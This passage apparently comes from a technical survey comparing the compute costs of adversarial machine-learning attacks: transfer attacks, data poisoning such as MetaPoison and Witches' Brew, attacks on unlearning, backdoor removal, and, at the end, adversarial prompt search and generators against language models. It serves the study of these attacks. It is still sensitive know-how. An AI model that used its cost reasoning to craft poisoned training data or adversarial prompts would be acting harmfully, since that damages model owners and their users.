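| DI-MI with BMAT, single surrogate | 46.5% | 1.489 s | 1,201 MB |
| The same, with the surrogate also adapting in the final attack | 49.3% | 1.616 s | 1,290 MB |
| DI-MI with BMAT, Inception-v3 helper | 49.4% | 1.556 s | 1,157 MB |

BMAT raised the success rate of DI-MI by 7 to 10 percentage points but took more than four times as long and used about three times the memory. Processing 5,000 images would take about half an hour with DI-MI and about two hours with BMAT. The extra time would matter little to an attacker who needs only a few images.

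MBA provides much of the gain without the extra time, adding 4.3 points and leaving the time per image unchanged. The single-surrogate version of BMAT samples the surrogate's weights as MBA does, so DI-MI with MBA is the closer comparison. The nested search takes four times as long as DI-MI with MBA and adds 2.7 points, or 5.4 points if the surrogate keeps adapting in the final attack.

The time per image does not include the fine-tuning that MBA needs. In the later MABT paper, Liu and colleagues fine-tune the surrogate for 10 epochs in the same way as MBA. If each epoch covers the whole ImageNet training set, which has over a million images, this takes more than 10 million backward passes on single images. An attacker fine-tunes each surrogate only once, so the added time per attacked image falls as the number of attacked images grows.

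MABT itself takes little compute by comparison. Each outer step computes three gradients on the surrogate and one on each of three helpers, so three outer steps take 18 backward passes. The final attack takes 10 more. The total of 28 is nearly three times that of PGD with 10 steps, but MABT computes no second derivatives, so memory use shouldn't grow with the number of steps. For the 5,000 images in the experiments, the nested search adds 90,000 passes, which take less than a hundredth of the compute used for fine-tuning under the assumption above.

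Liu and colleagues ran MABT on an Nvidia H100 with 80 GB of memory. They report that resizing the image adds negligible time. Using a large diffusion model instead makes the attack stronger but takes much more time and memory. A smaller diffusion model, OFA-S, takes more computation than resizing but did worse, with an average success rate of 25.4% compared with 28.6%.

### Poisoning

Poisoning has the largest range of costs because the inner process is a training run. In the Witches' Brew paper, Geiping and colleagues estimated the cost of MetaPoison in epochs of ordinary training. For each of the 24 surrogates, an outer step takes three epochs: two for the look-ahead and one to train the surrogate further on clean data. They double this to allow for backpropagation through the look-ahead. Over 60 outer steps, this gives

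$$3 \times 2 \times 60 \times 24 = 8{,}640$$

epochs. The surrogates also need training beforehand, for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 23 epochs. The paper gives the sum as 253 and the total as 8,893, but the numbers from 0 to 23 add up to 276, which makes the total 8,916.

The slip hardly matters, because the estimate is rough anyway. For instance, it also doubles the epoch of clean training, although the attacker doesn't differentiate through that epoch. Without this doubling, the 60 outer steps would take 7,200 epochs. Geiping and colleagues add that caching and parallel computing could reduce the computation needed. All five MetaPoison authors also worked on Witches' Brew, so the people making the estimate knew the older method well. The victim models in Witches' Brew train for 40 epochs, so by the estimate, one MetaPoison attack takes as much computation as training more than 200 of them.

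Geiping and colleagues put the crafting time of Witches' Brew "on the order of one epoch", but the number depends on the share of poisoned images. Each of the 250 optimisation steps processes only the poisons, and the attacker repeats the optimisation from 8 random starts. If a step goes through all the poisons once, the crafting processes as many images as

$$250 \times 8 \times (\text{share of poisoned images})$$

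epochs of training. On ImageNet with 0.05% poisoned, this is exactly one epoch. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoned, it is 20 epochs. Doubling the figure for second derivatives, as in the MetaPoison estimate, gives 40, and training the clean model takes another 40. Even so, Witches' Brew needs about a hundredth of the computation of MetaPoison on CIFAR-10.

The difference is greater on ImageNet, where the attacker can download a trained model. Geiping and colleagues crafted the poisons in less than four GPU-hours on Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti cards and estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU-days on the same hardware. The ratio is about 3,000 to 1, though only the smaller figure was measured. Both figures are consistent with the epoch counts, since 500 GPU-days for about 8,900 epochs is 1.35 GPU-hours per epoch, which makes four GPU-hours about three epochs.

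Witches' Brew used less compute than MetaPoison and also succeeded more often in the paper's comparison. Cutting its optimisation steps from 250 to 50 lowered its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 91% to 40%. However, Geiping and colleagues found that applying random crops and flips during crafting could replace an ensemble of eight models, which saves the 280 epochs needed to train seven additional models.

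They also tested two versions of feature collision within the same procedure, with one network and the same augmentation. Neither version accounts for how training will change the weights. The table gives success rates with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned.

| Objective | Small six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye (feature collision with several poisons) | 79% | 4% |
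| Poison Frogs (feature collision) | 53% | 1% |

The perturbation budget was 32/255 for the small network and 16/255 for the ResNet-18. An attacker could do nearly as well on the small network without considering training, but on the ResNet-18 the simpler objectives saved little and almost always failed.

Differentiating through a complete training run can take less computation per outer step than MetaPoison's many short look-aheads. In the metagradient attack of Engstrom and colleagues, each outer step trains one model for 12 epochs. If REPLAY uses two levels of checkpoints, training and recomputation take at most 36 epochs, and the backward sweep takes the equivalent of another 16 to 24. The total is equivalent to 52 to 60 epochs, compared with $3 \times 2 \times 24 = 144$ for an outer step of MetaPoison. These figures count only operations, and REPLAY's 32-bit arithmetic would make each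 operation slower than in ordinary training. The comparison would also change if the victim trained for much longer than 12 epochs.

### Unlearning requests

The attack on unlearning takes much less compute because training is already over and the inner process takes only one step. Huang and colleagues timed 1,000 outer steps of their attack on Nvidia A100 GPUs. The table gives GPU-seconds, averaged over five random forget sets.

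| Images in the forget set | White-box, CIFAR-10 | Black-box, CIFAR-10 | White-box, ImageNet | Black-box, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 553 | 808 | 945 |
| 20 | 71 | 545 | 795 | 1,053 |
| 50 | 71 | 549 | 1,095 | 1,497 |
| 100 | 72 | 550 | 1,758 | 2,200 |

On CIFAR-10, the white-box attack was nearly eight times as fast as the black-box one. In each step, the timed black-box version averages over five random directions, with two runs of the unlearning procedure for each. The size of the forget set made no difference to the running time on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet, with its larger images and model, 100 images took more than twice as long as 10.

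On ImageNet, the black-box attack took only 17 to 37% longer than the white-box one. Huang and colleagues don't explain why the gap is so much smaller. Under the cost model it should be larger, because one white-box step takes at most about four units, while ten runs of the unlearning procedure should take more than ten. Differentiating through the update may be unusually slow for the larger model, or the two attacks may process different amounts of retained data.

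The faster attack isn't always the stronger one. On CIFAR-10 with 10 images, the white-box attack on plain gradient ascent lowered retain accuracy by 91 points on average, and the black-box attack lowered it by 39. On ImageNet with 10 images, the white-box attack lowered it by 32 points and the black-box attack by 69. With 100 images, the white-box attack was stronger again, at 97 points to 26. Results varied widely between small forget sets on ImageNet, so an attacker with few images might gain more from trying several sets than from searching longer on one.

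The timings are for a single run, but the success rates come from a search over the attack's settings. Huang and colleagues tried at least six step sizes and up to 5,000 outer steps. On CIFAR-10, one white-box run of 5,000 steps would take about 6 minutes. Six would take about 36 minutes, which is still a short time for an attack that can make a model unusable.

Choosing the worst of 3,000 random sets of real training images is a much weaker attack, but it takes no fewer unlearning runs than a short black-box search. It needs 3,000 runs, while 1,000 black-box rounds need at least 2,000.

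### Removing a backdoor

I-BAU is a defence, so its speed should be compared with that of other defences. Zeng and colleagues report that when the backdoor had a single target class, I-BAU took effect more than 13 times as fast as the most efficient of six earlier defences.

Part of I-BAU's advantage comes from its formulation of the problem. Several earlier defences reconstruct a separate trigger for every class the attacker might have chosen, or train additional models to reconstruct them all at once. With 1,000 classes, the first approach requires 1,000 searches. I-BAU needs only one, because it doesn't require the target class to be identified. Running a single search would save time even without an implicit hypergradient.

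The hypergradient may also reduce the number of rounds. Zeng and colleagues first tried ordinary adversarial training with a single perturbation for all images, which ignores the indirect term. Across 20 runs, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly and erratically, and the results varied greatly between runs. They attribute this to both the missing term and the existing algorithm they used for creating the perturbations, so the test doesn't separate the two causes.

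### Attacks during prediction

The Distribution Invading Attack on test-time adaptation saves time by leaving out the inner step. Wu and colleagues leave it out because the full bilevel gradient can be inconsistent and can require a lot of computation.

In the cost model, an attack without the inner step takes 500 units, one for each round. Simulating one adaptation step and differentiating through it would raise the total to roughly 1,650 to 2,000 units, or 3.3 to 4 per round. It would also use more memory, because the attacker would have to keep the adaptation step's intermediate results. Since simulating the step made little difference to success, leaving it out is the better choice against most victims that use batch normalisation.

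Truncation offers a similar saving, roughly half the computation, against classifiers that read fitted weights. Each round of the fully unrolled attack simulates 10 fitting steps and takes 24 to 31 units, while each round of the truncated attack, TMO, simulates 5 and takes about 13 to 16. TMO was also the stronger attack.

### Text

These counts don't carry over directly to attacks on language models, because text is discrete. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can compute the slope of the loss with respect to those numbers, but a small step along the slope usually lands on a point that matches no token. Rounding to the nearest token tends to restore the original one, so PGD's small steps usually leave the prompt unchanged.

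One alternative is to run a separate search for each prompt. In every round, the attacker uses one backward pass to rank possible token replacements, then tests many of them with forward passes and keeps the best. The ranking is approximate because the gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. The attacker needs many rounds and has to start again for each new prompt.

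The other alternative is to train a generator, a second language model that learns to write adversarial prompts. Most of the cost then comes at the start, and each new prompt takes only as long as generating some text. If training the generator costs $G$, searching for one prompt costs $c$ and generating one costs $g$, the generator becomes cheaper after

$$\frac{G}{c - g}$$

prompts. For example, if training takes 20 GPU-hours, a search takes 10 minutes and generation takes about a second, the generator pays off after about 120 prompts. This assumes that both methods succeed equally often.

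Nesting would multiply the compute needed for a search over tokens. If an attacker wants a text that will still work after the model's owner has trained on it for 10 steps, testing 500 replacements exactly would mean simulating 5,000 training steps in every round. *Winter Soldier* avoids both the search and the simulation by using continuous parameters and gradient matching. A generator could spread the compute for a nested search over many prompts, but training the generator would then include the inner process. Liu, Huang, Geiping and their colleagues timed their attacks only on image models, and none of them compared a nested attack with per-prompt search or a trained generator. Their timings therefore can't show which method would be fastest on text.
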